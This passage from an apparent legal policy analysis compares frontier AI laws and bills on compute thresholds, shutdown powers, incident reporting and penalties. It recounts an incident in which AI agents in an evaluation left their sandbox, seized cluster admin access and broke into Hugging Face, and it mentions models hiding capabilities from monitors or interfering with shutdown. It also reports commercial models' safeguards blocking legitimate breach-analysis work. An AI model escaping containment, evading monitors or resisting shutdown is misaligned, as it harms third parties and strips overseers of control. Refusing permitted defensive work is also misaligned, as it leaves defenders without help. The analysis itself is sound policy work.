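Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a more powerful model's answers, can make the difference larger. If the smaller model has 30 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens of such answers, its own training takes 9 × 10^23 operations, well below the EU's threshold. The original model may have needed a thousand times as much, and some of its abilities would pass to the smaller one. S.B. 53 does not expressly add the original model's training to the smaller model's. The Kill Switch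 Act's wording is broader, because it refers to the computing used to "develop" a system, which might include producing the training answers.

A model can also become more capable after training if its developer lets it work on each problem for longer. For example, it might try 50 solutions to a programming problem, test them and keep the best. The same model could therefore be harmless with ten seconds per task and dangerous with ten hours. The extra work takes a lot of computing, but the thresholds count only the computing used in training. Epoch declined to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores because so much of their performance depends on computing done after training.

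Compute thresholds can also cover models that are not especially dangerous. Epoch estimates that training the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 took more than 10^25 operations, though these estimates are speculative. A video generator can cause serious harm, such as through deepfakes, but it is much less likely than a coding agent to hack a power company. As chips get cheaper, the thresholds will cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

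### ESM3, a protein model below the thresholds

Compute thresholds work especially poorly for specialized models, which can be powerful in one field after relatively little training. ESM3, for example, designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to develop vaccines and treatments, but someone might also use it to improve a biological weapon.

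*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The paper attributes this figure to the smallest of three versions, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but that is probably a mistake. With the 771 billion training tokens the paper reports, the usual formula gives that version only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and would reach 10^24 operations if it were trained on the data two or three times over.

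Anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, while the company that makes it controls access to the larger versions and filters requests. So the version that would be easiest to misuse is even further below the thresholds than the paper suggests.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate models below 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It must find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most capable general-purpose models. The criteria include the type of data a model takes in and produces, and the Act lists biological sequences as an example.

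But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, and ESM3 may not qualify. The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, suggest its function and design new proteins, but these tasks are all within biology. One recital supports coverage because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general. In its guidelines, however, the Commission expects a general-purpose model to generate language and gives models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the category.

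The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still designate ESM3 if it read the definition broadly. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate the model in a meaningful way. They would prefer the Commission to both designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines. Amending the Act so that a model could be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose would be a more lasting solution, but it would take much longer.

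It is less clear whether ESM3 is dangerous enough to designate. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, including design and weaponization. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and that getting materials and a laboratory would still be difficult. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The Commission would therefore need evidence of what ESM3 enables people to do, and it should not designate every protein model merely because proteins can be dangerous.

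American regulators would find it harder to cover ESM3. California would need new legislation, and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is more flexible because it requires the Secretary of Commerce to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A regulation under the bill could cover protein models with specified abilities, regardless of their compute.

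### The case for using compute

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training ends. A company must decide how many chips to use and for how long, so it can predict its total compute well in advance and prepare safeguards while the model is still in training. By contrast, a test of whether the model can help make a virus is reliable only once the model is capable enough to be tested.

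S.B. 53 partly reflects this reasoning. According to AGORA, when California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell early that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute thresholds do well on the first two criteria. Capability tests are more complicated, and two competent evaluators can get different results by giving the same model different tools or instructions.

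Compute is also a reasonable guide to ability across models from the same period. Epoch calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score better on standard tests. The frontier laws are meant to cover a few companies among thousands, and a rough measure is often good enough for that. Almost no ordinary business could cross the threshold of 10^26 operations by accident.

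Outsiders have trouble verifying a model's training compute, even though the formula is simple. When developers don't publish enough information, Epoch may infer compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. A model estimated at 7 × 10^25 operations could therefore easily be above or below California's threshold. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to tell them. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, as saying that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model. Unlike a regulator with access to training records, a journalist usually could not check such a statement.

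Brookings mentions the concern that companies might keep training compute just below 10^26 operations to avoid S.B. 53. This would put a leading developer at a disadvantage if its competitors were training at 10^27. A company slightly behind the frontier is more likely to do it, especially if its training methods are efficient, because it might barely have to change its plans.

These arguments support using compute as a first filter but not as the only test. The EU's approach is the best in the table because it clearly presumes that models above a compute threshold are covered, and it also lets the Commission add a dangerous model below the threshold. It would work better if the Commission's guidelines made specialized models easier to include.

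### Who can move the thresholds, and in which direction?

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for updates. The Under Secretary must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and can raise them by regulation, but cannot lower them. A change cannot take effect until 180 days after the final regulation is published.

The criteria for these reviews could justify lowering the thresholds, which the bill prohibits. The Under Secretary must try to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms can make smaller models dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it, and the bill's limits on state laws might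 stop states from regulating it.

The one-way rule protects small companies from suddenly coming under the law because a regulator lowered a threshold. Congress could keep most of that protection by letting the regulator lower thresholds only after a public finding of danger and with a long notice period.

California's first set of recommended definitions is due by 1 January 2027, with new recommendations every year after that. Under the law, the recommended definition of "frontier model" should follow the frontier of AI development, which would keep the number of covered models manageable. Epoch projected in 2025 that there would be more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, and a regulator might struggle to supervise them all. But a model that can help someone make a virus remains dangerous after a better model comes out. The Legislature acknowledged in S.B. 53 that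 models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require more legislation.

Gluck describes the New York regulator's rulemaking power, but it is unclear whether that power extends to the compute threshold in the RAISE Act. The threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be hard to change because doing so would require a joint resolution of Congress, as Biometric Update explains. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

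The Kill Switch Act would allow the fastest changes to its coverage. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would consider the burden on small businesses and whether a system could advance cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which would only allow updates to raise the thresholds, the bill would let the Secretary include a smaller model with dangerous abilities. An administration that opposed regulation could also narrow the definitions to cover almost no one.

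## Who could order a frontier system to be shut down?

No US statute expressly lets the federal government shut down a dangerous AI model. When the administration wanted to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which are meant to restrict what foreigners can obtain. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a power designed for shutting down dangerous models. The UK's proposed superintelligence ban would create two such powers, and the European Commission already has one.

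### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu said the breach showed the need for mandatory safeguards (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). But the bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a drafting date of 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may be why the bill is poorly suited to it.

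The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to maintain a kill switch. A company would need the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

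A shutdown control is useful only if the model cannot interfere with it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A shutdown control on that cluster might have failed when the company needed it, so the rules should require controls on separate equipment.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if a model does any of the following:

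- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend
- pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

These triggers are much easier to meet than the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, and most of them require no harm. The last, pursuing an unintended goal, is so broad that it would arguably cover a customer-service agent that learned to end calls quickly instead of solving problems. But nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

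Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and activity records, so a shutdown would not destroy the model or the evidence.

The order would have no expiry date. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. An expiry date would be useful because the bill never requires the Secretary to check whether the danger has passed.

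### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as posted on Trahan's website, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could act before an incident occurs, and could do so on a referral from an independent verification organization. An order could cover development and internal use as well as public release.

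The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis, and the Secretary must apply any relevant testing methods the department has published.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses by 15 April. If the Secretary issues a final order on 14 April, it lasts until 13 July. Each renewal can last up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts.

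At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but would also decide the outcome. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose six weeks of business to a poorly supported provisional order and, if the Secretary then let it lapse, never get a court ruling on non-constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

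The bill has two good safeguards that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the imminent risk is gone. Orders also cover modified versions of the model and, in most cases, later models trained substantially on its output, so a developer could not avoid an order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

The emergency power would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it much harder to use such a risk to justify export controls like those imposed on Anthropic in June. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, which could weaken the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills unchanged. Homeland Security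 would then have to argue that its order under the Kill Switch Act responded to a past incident and not to an imminent risk.

### British and European powers

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in ControlAI's draft, would let the home secretary issue a suspension notice to anyone who appears to have broken the act, or appears likely to break it, if their activity also creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The draft also provides for emergency directions, which require no violation and apply when an AI's ability in an area such as cyberattacks has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens UK security. A laboratory that had followed every rule could therefore receive a direction if its new model proved unexpectedly good at hacking.

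An emergency direction lasts up to six months. To renew it, the home secretary must review the evidence and give Parliament reasons. A suspension notice has no maximum length and needs no statement to Parliament, so a minister could avoid the stricter procedure by issuing a long notice whenever a violation seemed likely. The draft provides no right of appeal against either, so a company would have to seek judicial review, in which a court mainly examines whether the minister acted lawfully.

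Alex Sobel, the bill's sponsor, has also proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centers in the UK to shut down, as a last resort, during an AI security or operational emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Parliament does not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026. In September, the government rejected a call for an emergency shutdown power, and the amendment it has promised to its own bill concerns a review of public services.

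In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers. A provider could challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

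| Power | Who decides | Evidence | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act order | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No limit | Reconsideration by the Secretary; federal appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Hearing before the Secretary or a designated officer |
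| FRONTIER Act final order | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable | Federal district court |
| UK suspension notice | Home secretary | Reasonable belief in a violation and a risk of contributing to superintelligence | Set in the notice | Judicial review only |
| UK emergency direction | Home secretary | Reasonable belief that an AI's skill threatens national security | Up to 6 months, renewable | Judicial review only |
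| UK data center amendment | A secretary of state | An AI security or operational emergency | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Restriction is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | EU courts |

### Would any of them have worked on the Hugging Face breach?

An internal research prototype did most of the damage during an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype. Agents using the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

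| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | During training, an agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal server |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, and agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
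| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, while the bill exempts structured testing, and that it involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers companies that offer their systems to others. OpenAI could rely on both points.

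Homeland Security could counter that the attack fell outside the exemption, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and an attack on another company's servers was no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the whole evaluation was exempt. The department could also argue that the bill covers the prototype. OpenAI's commercial products probably make it a covered company, and the bill defines covered technology by computing cost alone, so a covered company's internal models might count too, though this is a less natural reading.

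Rep. Ted Lieu has said the bill applies "after you complete your model" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That would not cover accidents during development. Congress could fix this by expressly covering internal models and ending the testing exemption as soon as a system reaches anything outside the test environment.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power fits the breach better because it covers development and internal use. However, the Secretary would have had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which would have been difficult. The agents had shown that they could attack a real company without human direction, but they were looking for test answers and did limited harm. The Secretary could plausibly have issued a provisional order against further hacking tests with weakened safeguards. An order withdrawing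 GPT-5.6 Sol from every customer would have been much harder to justify.

If the same test had taken place in Britain, a UK emergency direction would have been the easiest power to use, because the agents' hacking ability was obvious and the home secretary would not have needed to prove a crime or predict a billion-dollar loss. But the draft's offenses apply only to activities carried out in the UK, so the home secretary probably could not have enforced a direction about a test in California. The data center amendment has the same geographical limit. The European Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August, after the test, and its power to withdraw models from the market is poorly suited to a prototype that had not been released.

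### When would the government have learned of the breach?

The government learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. By 16 July, the company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after the FBI had been notified.

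Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI had no federal duty to report an incident involving an internal model. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that, according to a White House official, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing. But on 31 July, the Republican chair and the top Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee were still asking OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

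The proposed reporting rules would not have helped much. If the deadlines ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, a report would have been due by 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, 25 July under the EU's Code of Practice and 4 August under the AI Kill Switch Act. All three dates fall after OpenAI's public announcement and more than a week after the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

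Reporting requirements could have produced an earlier warning. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders handling the July security incident did not understand the wider significance. The May activity happened during training, so the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing might not have applied. If the bill covered the prototype and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack. The FRONTIER Act could have required a report within 72 hours if the activity counted as a loss of control.

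A company that has just found an escaped agent may not know enough to write a full report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a detailed report would interfere with the response, the company should send a simple notice first and the details later. For a shutdown power, this is clearly better than a 15-day wait, because an official cannot stop an attack without knowing about it.

### Released weights and dependent services

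A shutdown order works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer cannot shut down copies of published or stolen weights on other people's machines. Lieu said that the AI Kill Switch Act as written would not affect open-weight models. A FRONTIER Act order could stop a developer from publishing more copies, but would not bind a stranger who already had one and acted alone.

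A government with power over data centers could shut down some of these copies without the developer's cooperation. That power would not cover copies running in another country or on equipment in someone's office. Shutting down a data center could also be very disruptive, since it may serve a bank, a hospital and thousands of small businesses with no connection to the dangerous model.

Even an order aimed at a single model can interrupt services people depend on. If an ambulance service used the model to sort emergency calls, a sudden shutdown could delay help. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary restrict particular users or purposes, so an order could block autonomous hacking but still allow call sorting. The UK draft requires the home secretary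 to consider less restrictive measures before giving an emergency direction.

Shutting down a model can also take it away from people defending against an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July breach with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A shutdown order could similarly force other defenders to find a substitute, so regulators should let them keep access where this is safe and require operators of essential services to practice switching to a backup.

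## How would violations be found and punished?

Most frontier AI laws and bills depend on developers to report their own violations, with some help from auditors, employees or inspectors. Penalties differ far more than reporting duties. California caps a company's penalty at $1 million per violation, while the UK's superintelligence bill provides for life imprisonment.

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons. A competitor is about to release a similar model, so managers skip the test. Nobody outside the company can see that they skipped it.

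### Reports, audits and whistleblowers

In California, a company that skipped a required test would still have to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments when it released the model. It could admit that it skipped the test, or commit a second violation by writing a misleading summary. S.B. 53 does not require an auditor to check the summary, so the Attorney General would probably learn the truth only from an employee. California law protects safety staff who report the company, but New York's RAISE Act does not protect employees who do so.

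An auditor would be more likely to notice that a company had skipped a test. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text on Trahan's website, the annual auditor must describe any material departure from the company's framework and the company's reasons for it. But if the company skipped the test just after one audit, the next might be almost a year away. The independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess the very largest developers report more often, and they can refer violations directly to prosecutors.

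Under the bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce, who supervises companies, receives an unredacted copy of the annual audit report, but the US Attorney General, who would sue them, can demand only the redacted version. A company could try to redact any mention of a skipped test as a security matter. The Attorney General can demand the full text of an IVO's report, and Congress should probably apply the same rule to audits.

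Employees could also report incidents through a confidential channel that the bill opens to the public. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public, so an employee's warning could go unread. The bill also would not stop the company from firing the employee who sent it.

In the EU, the European Commission can demand a company's test records and examine its model. The AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations. The Sanders-Casar bill would have its new AI department monitor frontier systems throughout development, so officials might notice a missing test before release.

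### Compute registers and unobserved tests

ControlAI's draft UK bill would require providers of computing power to keep registers of their customers and report suspicions. These records could expose a secret project even if nobody reported the violation itself.

Suppose a small company says it is modeling the weather, then rents 20,000 AI chips from a provider for four months and uses them in a pattern typical of training a language model. The home secretary would have to publish guidance on which signs should make a provider suspicious, but the provider would have to record a customer's purpose only "so far as is known". The draft makes misleading the government about the register a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but that offense might not cover a customer who lied to the provider.

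The draft also allows "challenge inspections". An inspector could enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, question staff and require access to a model and its tools. The draft does not require a court warrant. The inspector could then test the model and order the company not to watch or record the test, except where its staff need to give technical help. The company could not keep the test's design or detailed results. The government could publish only general conclusions that did not reveal its methods.

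The secrecy is meant to stop developers from preparing for the test. A company that had seen an inspector's 200 questions about viruses could train its model to refuse those questions without making it any safer on other questions.

Testing in secret on the company's own computers would be difficult because they normally log every request. The inspector would have to trust the company to turn the logs off, or move the model to government equipment and accept some risk of theft. The company would struggle to dispute a bad result without knowing what the inspector had asked. If the case went to trial, prosecutors would probably have to disclose the method to the defense, and inspectors might then need a new test.

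The draft is unclear about how often inspectors could visit an ordinary developer. They could visit a designated provider of computing power without any suspicion of an offense. They could also visit anyone the home secretary reasonably suspects of one of the main offenses. The draft also covers companies with "monitoring obligations under section 13", but that section contains only safety precautions. If a court read the phrase strictly, inspectors could not make routine visits to developers and might never visit the company that skipped its test.

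### Who can sue?

Public officials would bring nearly all the cases. Only California's Attorney General can collect S.B. 53's penalties, although an employee can sue over retaliation. New York's Attorney General enforces the RAISE Act, which expressly rules out private lawsuits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The New York law lets a large developer argue that someone else caused the harm. Someone injured by a model would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence.

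The FRONTIER Act would let the US Attorney General sue, as well as any state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports. This would give California a role even if the act overrode much of S.B. 53. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause the state's case, which could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue first and settle for a small penalty.

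In the EU, the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office, but the Act does not give them a right to damages.

ControlAI's draft UK bill might accidentally allow private prosecutions. In England and Wales, anyone can start a criminal prosecution unless a statute requires official consent, and the draft doesn't require it. A campaign group could in principle prosecute Google DeepMind. The Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and stop it, but a consent requirement would be simpler, given how uncertain the offenses are.

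### The penalties

| Law or bill | Main enforcer | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and 10 years in prison if willful |
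| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, probably with the Justice Department | No maximum; at least $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Home secretary and prosecutors | For companies, 10% of worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater; for individuals, life imprisonment |
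| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New AI department and federal prosecutors | For companies, dissolution; for individuals, 20 years in prison |

Several texts set smaller penalties for paperwork violations. New York's Department of Financial Services can charge a large developer up to $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent penalty is $10,000 a day.

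The FRONTIER Act sets no fine for some violations. The main punishment for an IVO that knowingly misrepresented its findings would be losing its license. A very large developer that failed to keep the records behind an assessment would not be fined either, though a court could order it to comply. A company might prefer facing a court order to handing over damaging records.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is unusual because it sets a minimum fine but no maximum, according to the text on congress.wiki. A judge could not fine a small company less than the minimum, even if it had misunderstood the rules.

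The UK table entry covers only the ban itself and the prohibition on automated AI research. A company that ignored the required precautions on dangerous skills would pay a fine, which the home secretary would set later by regulation. The draft attaches this fine to the wrong subsection, so Parliament would have to correct the error before anyone could rely on the provision. Anyone who defied a suspension notice, an emergency direction or an inspector could face up to two years in prison and a fine with no stated limit.

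After a conviction under the ban, a UK court would also have to confiscate the model's weights, training data, code and hardware, and order their destruction unless investigators needed them. Losing these could be worse than the fine for a developer whose main asset is one model.

Reports differ on what would happen to a company that violated the Sanders-Casar bill. Sanders and Casar call the penalty a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. ExecutiveGov reports that this penalty was still in the bill when the sponsors introduced it. Tom's Guide says a company would lose its authorization to operate and could forfeit its intellectual property and assets. Google, for example, could still run its search engine if it lost permission to develop advanced AI, but not if it were dissolved.

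### One violation and a 30-day refusal

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual turnover and commits one violation that lasts a day. The government then orders it to shut down the model, but the company keeps selling access for 30 more days. Assume it has no earlier violations and that each text covers its conduct.

The UK calculation has two parts. Ten percent of turnover is $4 billion. For a continuing offense, a court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover:

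$40 billion ÷ 365 × 5% × 30 days ≈ $164 million

The total is about $4.16 billion, before any fine for defying the order. The draft also treats each day of a continuing offense as a new offense. Read literally, that might allow a separate 10% fine for every day, or $120 billion for the refusal alone. The much smaller daily fine suggests that the drafters did not intend this.

Suppose the new model raises the company's revenue by 10%, or $4 billion a year. That is about $329 million over 30 days. If computing and other costs take up half of that, the company makes about $164 million by keeping the model on the market.

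| Law or bill | Calculation | Maximum | Compared with the $164 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | One violation; no shutdown power | $1 million | Less than 1% |
| RAISE Act | One violation; no shutdown power | $1 million | Less than 1% |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million + 30 × $10 million | $301 million in civil penalties | 1.8 times |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million + $20 million, once or for each day | $22 million or $602 million | 13%, or 3.7 times |
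| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least 31 × $1 million if the company never took part in testing | No maximum; at least $31 million | At least 19% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, once or twice | $1.2 billion or $2.4 billion | 7 or 15 times |
| UK bill | 10% of turnover + daily fines | About $4.16 billion | 25 times |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Dissolution | The whole company | Far greater |

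The EU total depends on whether the Commission fines the company separately for the original violation and for refusing to withdraw the model. The Kill Switch total depends on whether the $20 million applies once or for each day the company refuses to comply. Refusing would be cheap under a single fine but very expensive under a daily one.

The gain could also last much longer than 30 days. If customers who switched to the new model stayed for a year, the company would make about $2 billion in profit. The FRONTIER Act's $301 million in penalties would take only 15% of that, and a single EU fine would take 60%. The threat of prison might still deter the executives, who would have to serve the sentence themselves even if the company paid their fines.

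### Are small fines just a cost of doing business?

The skipped biological test is a harder case than open defiance, because the company might never get caught. To deter a company that cares only about money, a fine has to exceed:

gain from the violation ÷ chance of getting caught

If skipping the test lets the company release its model 30 days early, and it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $820 million to deter it. S.B. 53's maximum is $1 million, and New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's maximum at $10 million for a first violation. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would reach only $365 million after a year.

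Penalties could add up if a company broke several promises at once, but fines under S.B. 53, California's frontier AI law, would still be small for a large AI developer. The state's older unfair competition law, which it is using against OpenAI, allows only $2,500 per violation. But courts can sometimes count each affected consumer as a separate violation, so the total could be much larger than under S.B. 53.

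Supporters of modest fines can fairly reply that fines are only part of the punishment. A public finding that a company skipped a weapons test could drive away business customers, help injured people win lawsuits and prompt stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act would also let a court order a company to comply, and a company that ignored the order could face further penalties. These pressures work only after someone discovers the violation, and they are weakest when customers have few good alternatives.

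Fixed fines also fall unevenly. One million dollars a day is trivial for a company with $40 billion in turnover, but within three weeks it could bankrupt a startup with $20 million. Fines based on turnover avoid this problem for most companies, but they work badly for a laboratory that has raised $10 billion from investors and sells nothing, because 10% of its turnover is zero. Under the UK bill it would pay at most £18 million, plus anything confiscated. Basing fines on AI spending as well as turnover would help. The FRONTIER Act includes AI spending in its test for which companies count as large.

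The state maximums are too low on their own to deter the largest developers. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, with a higher minimum for well-funded laboratories, would be a better penalty for breaking clear duties such as publishing a truthful report.

### Prison sentences and uncertain definitions

Supporters of severe penalties argue that a fine is useless after an irreversible disaster. A company that expects superintelligence to make it the richest in history might also accept almost any fine, but its executives would still fear prison. Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

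Unlike someone who builds a nuclear weapon, a developer may not know whether what they have built is prohibited, because it can be unclear whether a system outperforms people in most domains. Yet the Sanders-Casar bill would punish certain decision-makers even for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide. The sponsors' early summary also covers attempts to get around the prohibitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This argument is most persuasive for the precursors, some of which current models already show.

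The UK draft spreads criminal liability more widely. It treats anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for a company's offense as having committed it too. To use the draft's defense, an employee must show that they did not intend to contribute to an offense, could not reasonably have known that they might be doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. When choosing a sentence, the judge must consider how much control the person had, but a junior engineer could still face trial.

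Suppose a researcher in Bristol trains a coding model and finds that it is unexpectedly very good at breaking into networks. Officials need to know about this result, but it would also trigger the draft's presumption of risk against the researcher. The researcher might find it safest to stop testing or avoid such experiments altogether, which would leave the government knowing less about dangerous AI.

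Prosecutors may also hesitate to use a penalty that destroys a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing the investigation of its client Enron, and thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Dissolving a large AI developer could also leave hospitals and businesses without the models they use.

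Prison is easier to justify when an official has already told someone exactly what to stop. The FRONTIER Act reserves its 10-year sentence for people who willfully violate an emergency order or willfully cause someone else to violate it, so a researcher could not commit the crime by accident during an experiment. Requiring an order first would also suit the superintelligence bans, at least for work near the edge of their definitions. But deliberately building a system to overthrow a government could remain a crime without a prior order.

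### How the UK bill protects people who report themselves

ControlAI's draft includes a self-reporting scheme meant to solve the Bristol researcher's problem. The home secretary would have six months after the act became law to write the rules, which would be intended to stop people from hiding accidental or unintended results out of fear of prosecution.

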